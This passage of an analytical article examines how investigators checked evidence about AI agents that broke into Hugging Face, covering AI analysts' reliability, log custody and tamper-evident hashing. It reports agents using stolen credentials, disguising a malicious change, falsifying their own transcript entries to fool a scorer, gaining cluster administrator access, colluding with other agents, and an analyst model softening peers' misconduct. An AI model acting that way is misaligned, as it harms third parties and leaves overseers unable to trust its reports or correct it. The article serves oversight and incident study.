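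They also tested whether the transcripts were complete. They drew 100 messages at random from the board and told an AI analyst to find the agent that had written each one. It found the exact action for 93 of them, identified a likely author for six more and failed on one. Although an AI system did the searching, a person can check each of the 93 matches at a specific place in a transcript. Wijk and colleagues conclude that agents in their set wrote well over 95% of the messages. The sample alone supports a slightly weaker claim, since one failure in 100 is consistent with a true failure rate of about 5%.

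An earlier version of this test led OpenAI to supply more transcripts. OpenAI had first supplied about 285, which its staff chose by searching for signs of the intrusion. When the investigators sampled messages from the board, 15 concerned the attack on Hugging Face, and the AI analyst could trace only three of those to transcripts in the set. The investigators warned that they might be missing important events. OpenAI repeated the test on about 300 messages, traced only a quarter of them, and then supplied about 1,200 transcripts selected by a simple text search. While working with the larger set, the investigators discovered that agents had falsified some entries in their own transcripts.

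A small sample exposed a serious gap because the message board and the transcripts were separate records of the same events. But OpenAI supplied both, so comparing them couldn't reveal an agent missing from both.

The investigators could check some of the AI analysts' work by computation. The transcripts didn't give a time for each action, so the analysts wrote a program to estimate the times from clock readings that the agents happened to see. The program's median error on about 139,000 known times was 12 seconds, and 99.8% of its estimates were within five minutes. The worst was about nine hours off. OpenAI also looked up the true times of 20 actions, and the estimates were within a few minutes of them.

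### The charitable analyst

Most of the analysis had no such test, and Wijk and colleagues acknowledge that they deferred substantially to the AI analysts. They caught some mistakes late. One analyst left a large amount of data out of a draft figure, and another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. The investigators think a reasonable human researcher with the same instructions and enough time would have avoided most of these errors.

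The investigators also noticed that GPT-5.6 Sol often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reviewing. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's private code and had given the change a harmless-sounding description. The AI analyst's write-up did not make clear that this was malicious and deceptive, which the investigators considered substantially misleading.

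They then had a second AI analyst review the behavior, and its account was even more charitable. It said the first analyst might have overstated the problem, because the agent had approval from the message board and may have believed it had the code owner's approval too. But the board's approval came from other agents, many of which were taking part in the same attack.

The investigators saw no sign that either analyst was lying, but they were not confident that they would have detected a lie. A model that tends to absorb the viewpoint of whatever it reads could have written both accounts honestly, but a model protecting its peers might have written the same thing. GPT-5.6 Sol had already cooperated with other agents in activity it knew was unwanted, and the investigators worried that reading about this cooperation could make it more likely to collude again.

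They could correct the misleading summary only because the analyst had reported the episode at all.

### Custody of the records

Courts ask who has held a piece of evidence and whether anyone could have altered it. For AI logs, both the developer and the agents could have altered the record.

OpenAI attested that the transcripts were unredacted, and the investigators noticed no evidence to the contrary. But they had no direct access to OpenAI's systems and could only request records.

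The agents had altered some of the evidence. At least 96 transcripts, about 7%, contained entries that didn't match what had happened. The true number is probably higher, because the AI search missed some cases that the investigators found in other ways. All the cases the investigators found were small, obvious tests, and the agents said they were trying to fool the automated scorer they thought would grade them.

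Wijk and colleagues can't exclude subtler falsification, but they think it unlikely. They expect that agents that could erase their tracks completely would also have left some half-successful attempts behind, and they found none. The argument is sensible, but it depends on AI analysts being able to find attempts that were designed to escape notice.

The message board's chain of custody was weaker. By July 19, the day before OpenAI copied the board, agents had gained administrator access to a computer cluster that ran its hosting software. The investigators had seen only failed attempts to delete or edit messages, and thought the agents had little reason to do either. But they had no transcripts from the days when the agents gained that access, so they couldn't check what the agents did with it.

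The best-protected evidence was outside OpenAI. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, its staff found Hugging Face credentials on July 20 among files the agents had stored elsewhere. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of them while responding to the break-in, and that its own investigation had turned up the name of an OpenAI server. The two companies had reached the same conclusion from separate records. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, notes that Hugging Face also published code and evidence from its systems, while OpenAI's report is almost all text.

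Readers of the METR and Redwood report can check much less than its authors could. OpenAI had the right to remove any non-public information. The private version quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning, but OpenAI, citing intellectual property, allowed only thirty in the published one. The authors paraphrased others and marked the paraphrases. They also stated at the top that, except where noted, OpenAI had removed nothing else important to their conclusions. Readers can therefore see where the gaps are, but they have to trust the authors' judgement of what was important.

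### How directly people checked each finding

Some of the report's main findings depend on the AI analysts much more than others do. The table starts with the finding that depends on them least.

| Finding | Evidence | What people checked |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face | Separate records at the two companies | Staff compared the records |
| Some agents knew the attack was out of bounds | The agents' written reasoning | Investigators read excerpts |
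| The transcripts cover nearly all the authors on the board | 100 sampled messages | An AI analyst traced them, but a person can look up most of its answers |
| About 700 agents joined the attack | An AI search of every transcript | Spot checks at most |
| Most agents joined to learn how the scorer worked | AI labels for 100 agents' motives | Investigators had no time to inspect the labels carefully |
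| Agents rarely tried to deceive people | An AI search of every transcript | Some examples it found, but not any it missed |

The finding about motives attracted a lot of attention because it changed the public account. In Platformer's *The Hugging Face attack was worse than we thought*, the columnist writes that he had wrongly believed the agents wanted the answer key to their test. They had already worked out how to produce the answers before the attack. Messages on the board, which people can read, support that part of the finding.

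The agents' reasons for attacking anyway are less certain. The AI analyst labelled 97 of the 100 agents as interested in the scorer and 89 as interested in solutions or records of earlier attempts. When it had to choose a main motive, it chose the scorer for about 60% and solutions or earlier attempts for about 30%. The investigators say the two motives were often hard to tell apart. OpenAI's report, published the same day, puts more weight on the search for solutions. Readers can't determine which emphasis is right without the transcripts.

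The labels also come from what the agents wrote while working, the kind of evidence on which Anthropic's July account had relied too heavily.

The finding that agents rarely tried to deceive people is the most reassuring in the table and one of the hardest to check. The AI search behind it returned only a few weak examples, and the investigators say it could have missed stronger ones. Common Dreams gave readers the opposite impression when it summarised an opinion article that drew on the report, writing that the agents had hidden their behavior from OpenAI's human workers. The report describes extensive efforts to fool a scorer but very little reasoning about deceiving OpenAI's staff. Readers can catch that discrepancy by opening the report, but they can't check whether the search missed anything.

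Transcripts can support firmer conclusions when the question is more directly about what the text says. The UK AI Security Institute analysed 6,390 transcripts of nine models attempting hacking exercises. Its staff read a sample of failed attempts and noticed that one model kept refusing the task. They then found that about 30% of that model's transcripts consisted almost entirely of refusals. A search for one stock apology, which anyone with the transcripts could rerun, gave the same figure.

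The Institute had a language model label the messages for questions that required interpretation, such as whether a model had given up. It treated those labels as accurate to keep its account readable, but wrote that such results should preferably be validated. Most of the public's questions about the Hugging Face attack also required interpretation, such as why the agents did it and whether they meant to hide it.

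### Objections and the investigators' defence

Critics made three main complaints. The first was that OpenAI had set too narrow a scope for the investigation. The agreed period ended on July 13, and the seven questions did not cover how the behavior arose in training or whether it was part of a wider pattern. Platformer points out that between July 13 and 19 agents gained full administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters, and that the public knows little about what happened next.

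Others objected to calling the investigation independent, since OpenAI supplied the records, could redact the report and would decide whether to invite the same people again. Wijk and colleagues openly acknowledge this pressure, writing that METR depends on good relationships with developers and that they knew they might discourage companies from allowing such investigations. This influenced some of their drafting and redaction choices, but they stand by their conclusions. OpenAI had no obligation to let them in, and it gave them more data when they showed that the first set was incomplete.

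The third complaint was that the investigation relied on GPT-5.6 Sol. If models were colluding against people, such an investigation could fail when people most needed it. The investigators reply that a similar investigation without AI would have been "completely infeasible" in the time they had, and that AI let them understand the incident much faster.

The reading times support them, because no team could have read everything in six days. But people could have tested the analysts by reading a sample. At 50 hours per transcript, ten people working for a month could read about 32 in full and compare what they found with the AI summaries. At an assumed $150 an hour, this would cost about $240,000, which is less than the API credits. Difficult passages would slow the readers down. If the investigators drew the 32 at random after the AI analysts had finished, the sample would show how often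 the analysts softened or omitted ordinary misconduct, though it could easily miss a rare event.

### What better logs, other models and wider access would have changed

A tamper-evident log would have helped with custody. In one common design, the software gives each entry a hash calculated from that entry and the previous hash, so changing an old entry changes every later hash. If the developer sends the latest hash to an outside body every few minutes, neither the developer nor an agent can rewrite the entries it covers without causing a mismatch. The investigators could have used such hashes to confirm that the message board OpenAI copied on July 20 still contained everything agents had posted by July 13, and that nobody had edited the transcripts after the incident.

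These hashes wouldn't have exposed the 7% of transcripts with falsified entries, because an unaltered log can still contain entries that were false when written. Detecting those entries requires a second record from a machine the agent can't control, which Hugging Face's servers provided for the attack itself.

Using another developer's model as an analyst would have removed the most obvious conflict of interest. That model might still have shared some of GPT-5.6 Sol's blind spots, but if the two had described a transcript differently, people would have known to read it themselves. The investigators don't explain why they used only OpenAI's models. OpenAI may have been unwilling to send its models' raw reasoning to a competitor. If so, running another developer's open model on OpenAI's own computers could have been a compromise.

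Wider access would have helped most with questions about causes. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* lists what METR thinks a thorough investigation needs: the ability to run the models involved, complete transcripts, interviews with staff, and searches of the training data for similar behavior. The investigators had the interviews and most of the relevant transcripts, but they could not run the internal research model that accounted for about 95% of the agents, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it after the incident.

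That was a reasonable security precaution, but it ruled out some simple experiments. For example, the test's creators estimate that 30–40% of its target programs can't be exploited in the intended way, and the investigators think such impossible tasks helped drive the agents to cheat. Running the same model on only solvable tasks would have tested this directly, but the transcripts only cover what the agents did when some of the tasks were impossible.

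OpenAI could also have helped outsiders with little effort by publishing the exact instructions it gave the agents, which Forlini notes are missing from its report. The investigators write that the instructions clearly limited the agents to one method of attack, but readers can't see the wording to check.
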